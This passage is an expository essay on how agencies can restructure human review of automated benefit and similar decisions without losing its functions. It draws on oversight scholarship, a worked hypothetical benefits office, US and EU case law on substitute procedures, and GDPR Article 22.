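# Restructuring human oversight of automated decisions without losing its function

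## What human review of automated decisions is for

Public agencies and companies use software to decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview, or to advise the person who decides. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that someone adopts from software without real examination. Many laws and internal rules provide for human review, in which a person with the power to change the result examines the particular decision. Human review is one part of human oversight, which includes all the ways people watch, correct and stop an automated system.

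Review is slow and expensive, so organisations often want to restructure it by changing which cases people review, when they review them, who does the reviewing, or what information and powers reviewers have. Whether such a change leaves anyone worse off depends on what the review was doing before, and the rules that require review are a poor guide to that. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, observe that even policymakers who deliberately put a person into an automated process rarely specify what that person should accomplish.

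### One refused claim, four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a care worker applies for a means-tested benefit. The law counts wages in the month the claimant earned them. Her employer paid her March wages late, on 2 April, and her April wages on 30 April. The agency's software counts all the money that reached her bank account in April as that month's income, and refuses the claim because the total is over the limit. The refusal is wrong, and the software will make the same mistake with anyone whose employer pays late.

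Suppose first that an officer must approve every case. Her screen shows the refusal and the income figure, and no letter goes out until she presses "approve". If she opens the payslips, she will see the two pay dates and can correct the error. But she may have only two minutes for each file and trust the total, in which case the care worker gets the same refusal, signed by an officer.

Many agencies cannot afford that and have people check only selected cases. Selecting cases by estimated risk and issuing the other decisions without review is called triage. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces privacy rules in the EU's own institutions, describes a case similar to this one. In it, a welfare-eligibility system ought to pass a claim to a person when, for example, income records conflict with the income the claimant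 declared. The paper also lists as a common false assumption the belief that systems will automatically refer unusual cases to a person. A system can register high uncertainty and still decide a case if nobody has built a way to refer it. The care worker's claim is even harder to catch because the software did the sum correctly but added up the wrong things, so it may register no uncertainty.

Under the third arrangement, a person reviews the decision only on appeal. The refusal takes effect first, so the care worker has to understand it, suspect a mistake and find the time to contest it while going without the money. If she does appeal, the appeal officer has her own account of what happened, which the approving officer did not have. Claimants whom the software wrongly pays will seldom appeal, so most of these errors go uncorrected.

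Finally, people may supervise the system as a whole. A team studies refusal rates and complaints rather than individual files like the care worker's, and may notice that refusals are concentrated in trades where wages arrive late. It can then correct the income calculation for everybody who applies afterwards. The correction does not help the care worker herself unless the team also has the power to reopen old decisions and uses it.

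In practice, agencies mix these arrangements, and some researchers think they should. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that effective oversight often needs at least three layers: one that can halt or change individual results before they do harm, one that monitors behaviour over many cases and redesigns the system, and one that enforces legal and contractual duties.

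### What the reviewer is there to do

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person may play in an automated process. The person may correct results, take over or stop the system when it breaks down, give reasons, protect the dignity of the people affected, carry responsibility, stand in as proof that somebody did something, slow the process down, preserve a human job, or help users deal with the machine. The list is illustrative, and one person often plays several roles at once. For someone who decides claims like the care worker's, five functions matter most, and some depend more than others on having a person involved in each case.

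The most obvious purpose of human review is to correct errors. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency ran a system called MIDAS that, with no person involved, flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check, charged them with fraud and, when no answer came, began to take money from their tax refunds and wages. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a human reviewer had been involved, 44 per cent of the alleged frauds turned out to be wrong. The gap suggests that reviewers helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44 per cent is still a high error rate for a process that includes human review. After a class action, the state committed itself to human involvement in every fraud determination. However, correcting errors only requires something that can find a wrong decision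 and change it, which need not be a human. Crootof and colleagues point out that a policymaker worried about errors could instead demand better software.

Fitting a rule to unusual facts is a separate function of review. If the law really did count wages in the month they arrive, the refusal in the care worker's case would be correct by the rule but still a poor result, because she is no richer than a colleague whose employer pays on time. Crootof and colleagues give a medical example in which software that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available, which is reasonable for most patients but false for a practising Jehovah's Witness. Someone has to know the circumstance and have the discretion to act on it. This function needs a person in the unusual cases, which are hard to recognise without a person looking. However, an agency that treats every file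 as an exception no longer treats like cases alike.

Human review also gives people a hearing. A commentary in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, argues that bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what losing a benefit means. It also cites the American rule from *Morgan v. United States* that the one who hears must be the one who decides, which would rule out having a clerk take down the person's story and enter it into software that makes the decision. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, a human presence makes a decision more humane in itself. In the weaker one, which they find perhaps more palatable, the person matters because of what they do, such as taking in context or letting the claimant contest the result. On the strong version, every claimant needs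 a person, so any reform that leaves some claimants to software alone fails. On the weaker version, every claimant needs access to a person who can act on what they hear, but someone whose claim the software has just granted may not need to use it.

There is little evidence on how people experience this. A study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, cited by Crootof and colleagues, found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was used in them. But they cared far more about whether someone had gathered the data for that decision or a third party had aggregated it.

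A head of service can answer for a hundred thousand automated decisions without a person reviewing each one. But according to Crootof and colleagues, whoever answers for the result needs the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, the reviewer becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for results that he or she could not affect. Elish also uses the term "moral crumple zone", because the nearest operator takes the blame and protects the people who designed or bought the system, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. Gaube and colleagues count this among the worst outcomes of badly designed oversight, because it creates an illusion of control.

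Human review can also expose recurring faults, a role that Crootof and colleagues do not list separately, although correcting bias comes close. This requires seeing many cases and having the power to change the system, so a reviewer who sees one file at a time is badly placed to do it. An officer who fixes the care worker's income figure and moves to the next file leaves the fault in the software. But the supervising team depends on somebody recording such corrections, so a reform that cuts individual review may also reduce the information the team has to work with.

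The table sets out what each arrangement can do at best, assuming competent people with enough time.

| Function | Approves every case | Checks selected cases | Looks only on appeal | Supervises the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | In any case | In the cases selected | In refusals that claimants contest | In future cases |
| Fitting the rule to unusual facts | Where the file shows them | Where the selection picks them up | Where the claimant explains them | Only by rewriting the rule |
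| Hearing the person | Seldom; the officer reads a file | Seldom | Yes, for those who appeal | No |
| Answering for the result | The officer, if free to refuse approval | The officer for some cases, the agency for the rest | The appeal officer, after the harm | The head of the system |
| Exposing recurring faults | If someone collects the corrections | If the selection reaches the faulty cases | If the people affected appeal | Yes |

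The remaining roles tend to become apparent when someone proposes to remove a reviewer. Review can protect people by slowing decisions, since a faulty update does less damage on the first day if every refusal has to wait for an officer. Review also preserves jobs, and staff may defend it as a check on errors when they are partly concerned about their own posts. Crootof and colleagues would rather have the argument about jobs in the open. They also suspect that many reviewers today serve mainly to show that something has been done, whether or not it has.

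### A gate or a switch

The four arrangements also differ in the person's causal role. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes sorting human involvement by what would happen if the person did nothing. In a constitutive arrangement, no decision is made until the person contributes. In a corrective arrangement, the decision goes ahead by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it from outside the process. The paper calls the first a gate and the second a switch. The usual names are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but different disciplines use these terms so loosely that they no longer reliably distinguish the two.

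The distinction can be small in practice. On a well-known scale of automation levels, one step has the computer act if a person approves, and the next gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. The second step ranks as only slightly more automated. For Baum and Laux the difference is one of kind, and an agency crosses it by replacing "approve within a day" with "object within a day", even if the same officer uses the same screen. If the officer is off sick, the care worker's refusal is held up under the first rule but goes out under the second.

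Corrective involvement also varies in timing. A person may intervene before a result takes effect, study past results at intervals and adjust the system for the future, or set limits in advance on what the system may do. Only the first can change the individual decision, while the other two are ways to supervise the whole system. Appeal fits this scheme loosely, because the appeal officer changes an individual decision only after it has taken effect.

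Baum and Laux dispute that requiring human approval for every decision is a stronger safeguard than giving a person the power to intervene. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process, is in a position to do so consciously, and can intervene to reduce the risks substantially. An officer who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without real judgment, meets none of these conditions. Her click is a required step in the process, but no one is watching the process from outside. A well-prepared person who can intervene, but leaves most decisions alone and knows when to step in, may protect claimants better.

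Whether an approving officer counts as an overseer is partly a matter of definition. An officer who reads the payslips does correct errors, and Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles. But they think the combination strains her independence, because she is checking work that she is also producing. They recommend a separate overseer at a higher level, or a design that reveals disagreements between the officer and an independent benchmark. The number of human approvals is therefore a poor measure for judging a reform. An agency can require 100,000 approval clicks without having any oversight, so abolishing them may lose nothing.

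### Green's survey and his alternative

Rules often treat a person's click of approval as if it fulfilled the purpose of review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents from around the world. It uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so its subject is human review. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" involvement, a standard intended to separate real review from token review.

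Green first finds that the evidence does not support human oversight policies. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. When they do override the system, they typically make the result worse. For example, judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Green argues that a right to ask for review afterwards does not fix the policies, because it puts the burden on people who have already been harmed and who may lack the means or knowledge to use it.

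The second finding is that if reviewers cannot do what the policies expect, the policies make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame to lower-ranking staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. He had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective was disciplined, although the chief and the vendors had chosen to use the system.

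Green would therefore shift the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to institutional approval of the system. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, showing that its use crosses no red line (he would ban police facial recognition outright), that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes. If the agency relies on reviewers, it would also need evidence that they can do the job, preferably from experiments with lay people and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring in use. The agency would then publish the justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it before the system went live. Similarly, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the council's consent to use surveillance technology.

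He would still have people decide alone when a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software may handle most or all of it, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In mixed cases, people decide by default and use the algorithm only to the extent that rigorous research shows a benefit.

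Green's evidence, from studies published up to 2021, many of them on risk scores, bears on two functions of review: correcting errors and weighing what the software leaves out. The evidence is mixed even on these functions, since he reports that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. It has little to do with whether a claimant gets a hearing. His institutional stage makes the people who chose the system more answerable for it, but approval comes before the care worker applies and does nothing about her payslips. Green also calls for an institutional check, so an agency that cites him for dropping its reviewers without building one is applying only part of his argument.

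### Two rates and an example office

An agency needs two rates to measure whether reviewers correct errors. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions under review that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful-change rate is the share of right decisions under review that the reviewer makes wrong.

Consider a benefits office that makes 100,000 automated decisions a year, of which 3,000 are wrong. The office is invented, and so are all its figures. People review every decision, with a catch rate of 60 per cent and a wrongful-change rate of 1 per cent. They correct 1,800 of the 3,000 wrong decisions and spoil 970 of the 97,000 right ones. The number of wrong decisions after review is

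3,000 × (1 − catch rate) + 97,000 × wrongful-change rate,

which comes to 1,200 + 970 = 2,170. Review has removed 830 errors, fewer than half of what the catch rate alone would suggest. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by about 32 to 1, so a small rate of wrongful change does a lot of damage. At a wrongful-change rate of just under 1.9 per cent, these reviewers would spoil as many decisions as they repaired.

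Counting overrides does not show this. The reviewers above make 2,770 overrides a year. Another team could make the same number by catching 20 per cent of the wrong decisions (600) and spoiling about 2.2 per cent of the right ones (2,170). That team would end the year with 4,570 wrong decisions, against 3,000 without any review. Green notes that some regulators' guidance treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that review is not real. That may well be so, but frequent disagreement does not prove that review is real.

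Both rates give every error the same weight, though a wrongly refused claimant may lose her rent money while a wrongly paid one has to repay the money later. They also don't measure whether anyone listened to the claimant.

### The question for any reform

A reform keeps the function of human review if everything the old review did is still done for the same people, by someone or something able to do it.

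"Each thing" means that an equal error total is not enough. If approving officers used to telephone claimants about odd figures, some claimants got a hearing, and a more accurate calculation does not replace that call. "The same people" is needed because a lower error total can hide a loss to one group. For example, the office might end full review, install better software and cut its wrong decisions from 2,170 to 2,000. If the 2,000 now include most of the workers whose employers pay late, and the old officers used to catch those cases, those workers have lost their protection while others have gained.

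"Able to do so" refers to having the necessary powers. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The word "something" allows software or a changed rule to take over work that people used to do, where that work does not need a person.

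The hardest thing to establish is usually what the old review did in practice, rather than what it was supposed to do. If the officers who approved claims never opened a payslip, replacing them loses no error correction, but the office may still owe its claimants a review that works.

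## How courts decide whether a changed procedure still protects

Long before agencies used software, legislatures and agencies were replacing old procedures with cheaper or quicker ones. When someone lost under a new procedure, a court had to decide whether the protection was still there. The leading cases come from criminal trials, detention and social security in the United States, and from fundamental-rights law in Europe. None of them concerned an officer checking a computer's result. Only the social security cases would apply directly to an agency like the care worker's, and only if it were American. The others are useful examples of how to compare an old safeguard with a new one.

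### Twelve jurors, then six, then five

A criminal jury at English common law had twelve members, and American courts long followed that rule. Florida used six jurors in every case that did not carry the death penalty. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), a defendant who had asked for twelve jurors but got six, and was sentenced to life in prison, took his case to the U.S. Supreme Court. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees trial "by an impartial jury" but gives no number, so the Court considered the jury's purpose. It said a jury puts the common sense of a group of ordinary people between the accused and the state, and lets the community share responsibility for the verdict. A jury therefore has to be large enough to deliberate, resist outside pressure and have a fair chance of reflecting the community. The Court thought six people could do this as well as twelve, and cited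 a few experiments, mostly on civil trials, in which jury size had seemed to make no difference. The vote was seven to one, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors* (2026).

Georgia tried misdemeanours before five jurors, one fewer than in *Williams*. In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), every justice of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that five was too few. Justice Harry Blackmun's lead opinion, which only one colleague joined, relied heavily on research published since *Williams*. The studies suggested that smaller groups remember less of the evidence and are worse at correcting one another's biases, and that smaller juries reach less consistent verdicts and are more likely to convict an innocent defendant. Blackmun added that Georgia saved little time or money by doing without the sixth juror.

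One of Blackmun's points, about minority representation, follows from simple arithmetic. If a minority makes up 10 per cent of the people from whom a court draws jurors at random, the chance that a jury of *n* people has no member of that minority is 0.9 to the power *n*. That is 28 per cent for twelve jurors, 53 per cent for six and 59 per cent for five. Most of the loss came with the cut to six, which the Court had already approved in *Williams*. Many of the studies also compared six jurors with twelve, so they were evidence against *Williams* at least as much as against Georgia's five-person jury. Blackmun conceded that he saw no clear line between six and five, but he kept *Williams* and set the minimum at six. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but objected to the "numerology", because no one had tested the studies by cross-examining the researchers.

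Similarly, an agency that trims its review every year and compares each version only with the previous one may lose most of the protection without any single cut looking serious. It should compare each version with the arrangement that existed before the first cut.

### The objection in *Ramos*

Louisiana and Oregon had changed a different feature of the jury by allowing ten of twelve jurors to convict. In *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), four justices reasoned much as the Court had in *Williams*. They asked what unanimity contributes in modern society and found that it was not essential. A fifth justice voted with them on other grounds, which let the states keep the rule. *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) overturned it. The Court held that "trial by jury" for a serious crime meant a unanimous verdict when Americans adopted the Sixth Amendment in 1791, and it treated that meaning as decisive.

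The majority in *Ramos* objected to *Apodaca*'s method as well as its result, calling the earlier opinion a "breezy cost-benefit analysis" (quoted in *Brief for Petitioner*, Eisinger, Petillo and colleagues, 2026). In the majority's view, once the people have written a right into the constitution, judges should not ask whether it is still important enough to keep. Judges who may weigh a right's functions against its costs can weaken it gradually, and are most likely to do so when the costs are visible and the benefits are hard to count. The majority noted that the *Apodaca* justices had treated a hung jury, one that cannot agree, as a cost of requiring unanimity, although a jury that refuses to convict on doubtful evidence may be doing its job. An agency makes a similar mistake if it records a delay every time an officer holds back a case.

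There is a good reply to part of this objection. Whether a new procedure still does the old one's work is a separate question from whether that work is worth the money. *Ballew* shows that a reform can fail on the first question. Georgia's savings were too small to justify the change, but the lead opinion's main concern was that five people could not do what a jury does. An agency can adopt that standard and refuse to give up any function of review to save on staff costs.

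History also doesn't decide by itself which old features of the jury count. The jurors of 1791 were men, usually with property. Eisinger and colleagues report that Florida now warns of juries made up of male landowners from a single county if history controls. They answer, as *Ramos* did, that later amendments forbid such discrimination. That answer covers race and sex, but less obviously property. Someone still has to decide which customs were part of the right and which merely accompanied it, and it is hard to see how to do that without some idea of what the right is for.

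Finally, most review procedures are not based on a 230-year-old text. An agency that wrote "an officer must approve every refusal" into its own manual had a purpose for the rule and can ask whether another arrangement would serve that purpose better. The objection has much more force where a statute requires the officer. The legislature has already made the choice, and an office that drops the officer because its figures look good is overriding that choice without authority.

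The reply cannot make up for weak evidence. *Williams* relied on few experiments, and Eisinger and colleagues cite later research which found that six-person juries deliberate less well, return more volatile verdicts and include fewer minority jurors. Eisinger and colleagues are advocates for one side, but within eight years of *Williams* the lead opinion in *Ballew* had moved in the same direction. By then Florida and other states were convicting people with six jurors every week. The US Supreme Court will decide in *Kian v. Florida* (2026) whether they may continue. Hamed Kian, a chiropractor, kept seeing patients after the state had suspended his licence, and a jury of six convicted him. Root (2026) writes in *The Founders Revered the Right to Trial by Jury* that at least one justice, Neil Gorsuch, already seems ready to overrule *Williams*. The US Justice Department wants to keep it,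 partly because thousands of convictions could come into question (Lowrey, 2026, *DOJ Says 12-Juror Rule Would Cause Unwarranted 'Upheaval'*). The case was still awaiting argument in November 2026, when the Court let the federal government take part (Lowrey, 2026, *Justices Let DOJ Argue In Case Over Criminal Jury Size*).

Whatever the Court decides, the dispute shows how a reform that judges accepted on thin evidence can become expensive to undo, and how that expense then becomes an argument for keeping it. This is a reason to require evidence from anyone proposing a change before it is adopted, and to keep the means of reversing it.

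### Substitutes for habeas corpus

Habeas corpus lets a prisoner have a judge examine whether the detention is lawful. The US Constitution forbids Congress to suspend it except in rebellion or invasion. If Congress replaces it with another procedure, a court has to decide whether the replacement amounts to a suspension. The Supreme Court's decisions on this question have produced the idea of an adequate substitute, which is a new procedure with the powers needed to serve the old one's purpose.

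In *Swain v. Pressley* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a change in how prisoners convicted in the local courts of Washington, D.C. could challenge their detention. They had once been able to seek habeas corpus from a federal judge with life tenure. Congress instead required them to file a motion in the local court, where judges served fixed terms. The Court found that the motion could do what habeas did, because a local judge could hear the same complaints and grant the same relief. The only real difference was tenure, and the Court saw no reason to presume that judges without life tenure would fail to do the job, since most American criminal cases already came before such judges. The statute also let prisoners go to federal court if the motion proved inadequate or ineffective for testing a particular detention.

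The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), holding by five votes to four that a substitute for habeas corpus was inadequate. The United States was holding foreign nationals at Guantánamo Bay as enemy combatants. Military panels had confirmed that status in hearings where the detainee had no lawyer, could see little of the evidence and might not know the most serious allegation against him. Congress then removed habeas corpus and substituted review by a federal appeals court. The appeals court judges had life tenure, which made this substitute stronger than the one in *Swain* on the only point where *Swain* had found a difference. But Congress had told them to decide mainly whether the panels had followed the Defense Department's own standards and whether those standards were lawful.

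The majority named powers that this substitute had to have, without trying to list everything a substitute needs. Each power corresponds to something a reviewer of automated decisions needs. The right-hand columns of the table apply these powers by analogy to the care worker's refused claim, but no court has held that habeas corpus rules govern benefit claims.

| Power the Court required | The same power in a benefits office | What happens without it |
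|---|---|---|
| To correct errors, which includes judging whether the government's evidence is sufficient | To recalculate the income and reconsider how the software applied the rule | The reviewer can only confirm that staff followed the procedure |
| To admit relevant evidence in the detainee's favour that was missing from the earlier hearing | To accept payslips or an employer's letter that never reached the file | The reviewer checks the software against the software's own data |
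| To order release | To order payment, including arrears | The reviewer makes a recommendation that the department may ignore |

The Guantánamo scheme failed mainly because the appeals judges could not consider new evidence. The Court was willing to assume that the statute let them order release, but could not read it as also letting them consider evidence that came to light after the panel had finished. The Defense Department could convene a new panel to hear such evidence, but it did not have to.

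An appeal officer in the care worker's case would be in the same position if her screen showed only the data the software had used. She could correctly confirm that the deposits added up to more than the limit. But the pay dates that prove the refusal wrong would be in a letter she had no authority to consider.

Under *Boumediene*, how strong the review must be also depends on the quality of the first decision. A lighter review may be enough after a thorough and independent hearing, but the review has to make up for a poor one. When software refuses a claim without anyone having heard the claimant, the appeal is the first hearing. Automating first decisions therefore leaves an agency less room to weaken its appeals.

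Chief Justice John Roberts dissented. He thought the majority had condemned the substitute before anyone had tried it, and that the appeals court could have sent a case back to the military when new evidence appeared. That is generally a fair point, since experience often shows whether a procedure works. The majority answered that some detainees had already been in custody for six years, and they would have stayed in prison while the procedure was tested. Testing a new procedure is easier to defend when the people subject to it don't bear the risk of its failing, or when the old route stays open to those it fails, as it did in *Swain*.

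### Welfare hearings and what they cost

The Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids the government to take away a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City was ending people's welfare payments after a caseworker's recommendation and a notice that invited them to object in writing. A full hearing came only after the payments had stopped. The Supreme Court held that this was too late, because a person on welfare may have nothing else to live on and may be unable to fight the decision while looking for food and rent. The city had to offer a hearing first, at which recipients could speak, bring a lawyer if they had one, and question witnesses against them. An impartial official then had to base the decision on the evidence from the hearing and give reasons. Written objections were not enough, because many recipients could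 not write well and because people objecting in writing cannot respond to what the official seems to find important.

Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) came out differently. George Eldridge received disability benefits. A state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctors, told him that it thought his disability had ended and let him reply in writing. It then stopped the payments. He could have a full oral hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, but he wanted the hearing first, as in *Goldberg*. The Court refused, and set out three factors for deciding how much procedure a person is due:

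- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the first factor, the majority noted that disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so a recipient may have other income or can turn to welfare. On the second, it thought that whether a person is medically able to work usually depends on doctors' reports, which suit a written file, and that the claimant's credibility matters less than in a welfare case. On the third, it reasoned that hearings for everyone would cost a great deal and that some of the money would come out of the funds for other claimants. The dissenting justices pointed out that after Eldridge's payments stopped, a lender foreclosed on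 his home, creditors repossessed the furniture, and the family slept in one bed.

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the value given to the first factor. Suppose the example office refuses 10,000 claims a year and considers telephoning every claimant before the refusal takes effect. At $15 each, the calls cost $150,000 and prevent 200 wrongful refusals, or $750 for each one prevented. That looks expensive if the claimant has savings and will get the money back in a month, but cheap if she will lose her flat, even though the software is equally accurate in both cases. *Goldberg* and *Mathews* differ mostly in which of these people the Court took to be the typical claimant.

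The calculation also assigns no value to the other 9,800 calls, although each of those claimants got to speak to someone. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, raised this objection to *Mathews* in the year it was decided, arguing that the three factors treat procedure as a way of getting accurate results and leave out dignity and equality. This is one reason to be careful about using *Mathews* as a general test for human review, since the factors cover errors and the cost of preventing them but not the value of the hearing itself.

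### Why the reversal figures proved so little

The parties in *Mathews* argued over how often the agency got its first decision wrong. The reversal rate was 58.6 per cent among decisions that claimants had taken to a hearing, but 3.3 per cent among a much larger body of decisions, most of which had never reached a hearing.

Both can be accurate at once. Suppose an agency stops payments to 1,000 people, 56 of them appeal, and 33 win. The agency has lost 59 per cent of the appeals, and appeals have reversed 3.3 per cent of its decisions. Neither figure is the error rate. The higher one probably overstates it, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Treating the lower one as the error rate assumes that all 944 people who did not appeal received the right decision, but some may have been too ill to appeal or may not have understood the letter. Only examining uncontested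 decisions could narrow the range.

The Court also found reversals hard to interpret, because claimants could add new evidence at every stage and a doctor examined them again in 30 to 40 per cent of the appealed cases. A reversal might mean that the first official had made a mistake, that the claimant's condition had since worsened, or that a different official had seen better evidence. The majority concluded that bare statistics rarely measure fairness well, and gave them little weight.

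The Court in *Mathews* was right to distrust the reversal figures, but it is less clear that doubts about those figures should have given it confidence in the procedure. If no one knows the error rate, assessing the second *Mathews* factor, which concerns the risk of error, mostly means guessing how reliable doctors' reports are. An agency that cites a low reversal rate to justify thinner review has the same problem, and making appeals harder will itself lower the rate.

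### Questions for a rule and questions for a person

Some parts of a decision are the same for everybody, and reconsidering them in each case adds little and makes decisions inconsistent. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court separated these parts from the rest. To decide whether a disabled person could do some other job, the US social security administration used to call vocational experts to testify in each case about what work existed. Different experts gave different answers about similar people. In 1978 the government replaced much of this testimony with a published grid. An official determines the claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience, then looks up the combination in the grid, which gives a result of disabled or not disabled.

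Carmen Campbell had worked as a hotel maid until a back condition and high blood pressure stopped her. The official found that she could still do light work, and under the grid she counted as "not disabled". A lower court objected that no one had named a specific job that she could do. The Supreme Court upheld the grid because the number of jobs of a given kind in the national economy does not vary from one claimant to the next, so the government could settle it once by a public rule. Campbell's abilities were particular to her, and she was entitled to a hearing on them, with her own evidence. She could also argue that the grid did not fit her case, since the rules told officials not to apply it to someone whose abilities did not match its categories.

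A lookup table of this kind is close to simple decision software, and the division between general rules and individual facts applies to the care worker's claim. Wages count in the month the claimant earned them, which is a general rule that an agency can apply by machine. The date she earned her wages is an individual fact. The software wrongly treated the date of a bank deposit as proof of when she had earned the money. Nobody had adopted that assumption as a rule or given her a chance to dispute it.

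An agency can use *Heckler* to separate a decision into parts before deciding which ones need reviewers. Removing the officer from the look-up step loses little if the rule is public and correct. Removing the person who establishes the individual facts, or who can say that the rule does not fit, eliminates a protection that the Court insisted on keeping. The difficult parts are those that look general to a programmer but turn out to be guesses about individuals, such as a default value or a way of matching records.

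### The essence of a right in European law

European constitutional law allows governments to limit most rights but guarantees a minimum of protection. Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limitation to have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. The limitation must also be proportionate, which means that it must serve a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary and not burden the person too much in relation to what it achieves. The Charter's drafters drew on Article 19(2) of the German Basic Law of 1949, which forbids the state to infringe the essence of a basic right under any circumstances.

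Lawyers disagree about what this adds. On the absolute reading, the essence of a right is a core that the state may not enter for any reason. A court must first identify that core, then strike down any measure that reaches it without weighing competing interests. On the relative reading, the essence is whatever remains after a proper weighing. A disproportionate measure violates it, but a sufficiently strong public interest can justify almost any intrusion.

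Under the absolute reading, no one has found a reliable way to say where the core of a right ends, so judges who disagree about a case can draw the boundary in different places. The relative reading avoids this problem, but then the sentence about essence seems to add nothing, because the proportionality requirement already covers everything. German scholars also dispute whether the essence has to survive for each individual or only for society as a whole. If police lawfully kill a hostage-taker, nothing remains of that person's right to life, although everyone else keeps theirs. A reform of human review raises the same question when most claimants keep a real chance to contest a decision but a few, perhaps those who cannot use the online form, lose it altogether.

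The Court of Justice of the EU came close to the absolute reading in *Schrems v. Data Protection Commissioner* (2015). Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The Court annulled the European Commission's 2000 decision that American companies protected such data adequately if they signed up to the Safe Harbour principles. It held that a law giving the authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. It also held that a law giving people no legal means of seeing data about themselves, or of having it corrected or erased, fails to respect the essence of the right to effective judicial protection.

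The Court did not consider how much the surveillance had improved security. A year earlier, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, it had reviewed an EU law that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom. Because that law did not cover the content of the messages, the Court found that it left the essence of the right intact. The Court then weighed the law's harms and benefits and struck it down as disproportionate. The difference between the two cases suggests that the Court defines the essence narrowly and that most disputes will be decided on proportionality.

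The next case resembles *Boumediene*. The Commission and the American government replaced Safe Harbour with an arrangement that let Europeans complain to an ombudsperson in the US State Department. In 2020 the Court rejected this too, partly because the ombudsperson could not make decisions that bound the intelligence agencies and was not sufficiently independent of the government. The ombudsperson therefore could not give complainants what a court could.

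### Where the tests agree and where they conflict

These cases suggest similar questions for anyone judging a proposed change. What did the old procedure do for the person affected? Does the new one include the powers needed to do the same, and what evidence is there that they will be used? Which parts of the decision are general enough to settle by rule, and who can say that the rule does not fit a particular case? If the new procedure fails someone, what can that person still do, and how much will they lose in the meantime?

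The approaches conflict over whether some features of a procedure can never be traded for other benefits. Suppose the example office, whose figures are still invented, wants to abolish appeals to an officer and have a second program recheck every refusal. It has good evidence that wrong decisions would fall from 2,170 a year to 1,000. A judge who followed *Williams* would ask what the appeal was for, and might accept the change if its only purpose was accuracy. Under *Mathews*, the saving and the lower number of errors would both count in favour of the change. A judge who followed *Ramos* would first ask whether the law guarantees a hearing before a person. If it does, the 1,170 fewer errors would not matter. The strong version of the argument from dignity gives the same answer, as does the absolute reading of essence if access to a person is part of the core.

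No court has resolved this conflict in general, and an agency can't resolve it by collecting more data, because the two sides disagree about whether the data matter. But the agency can find out which side's approach applies to a given feature. Where a constitution or statute requires the feature, as data protection and AI laws do for some decisions, the agency has to keep it and may only look for better ways to provide it. Where the agency created the feature itself, the right questions are about the feature's function, and data can help answer them.

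The two sides also differ less in practice than in theory. Eldridge lost his claim to an early hearing, but he could still have a full one later. The prisoners in *Swain* still had a judge who could free them, and Campbell could bring her own evidence and dispute the grid. Even when the judges most willing to weigh costs approved these changes, people could still put new facts before someone with the power to change the result. The judges all assumed that this someone would be human, so their decisions do not directly address a program that can read the care worker's letter, understand it and order the payment.

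## What current law requires of the human role

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main statutory limit on removing people from decisions, and it binds both companies and public bodies. The European Commission has proposed loosening it. National governments spent most of 2026 negotiating over the proposal, and the European Parliament has not yet taken a position.

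### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as refusing them a benefit clearly does. An organisation may still let software decide alone when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented.

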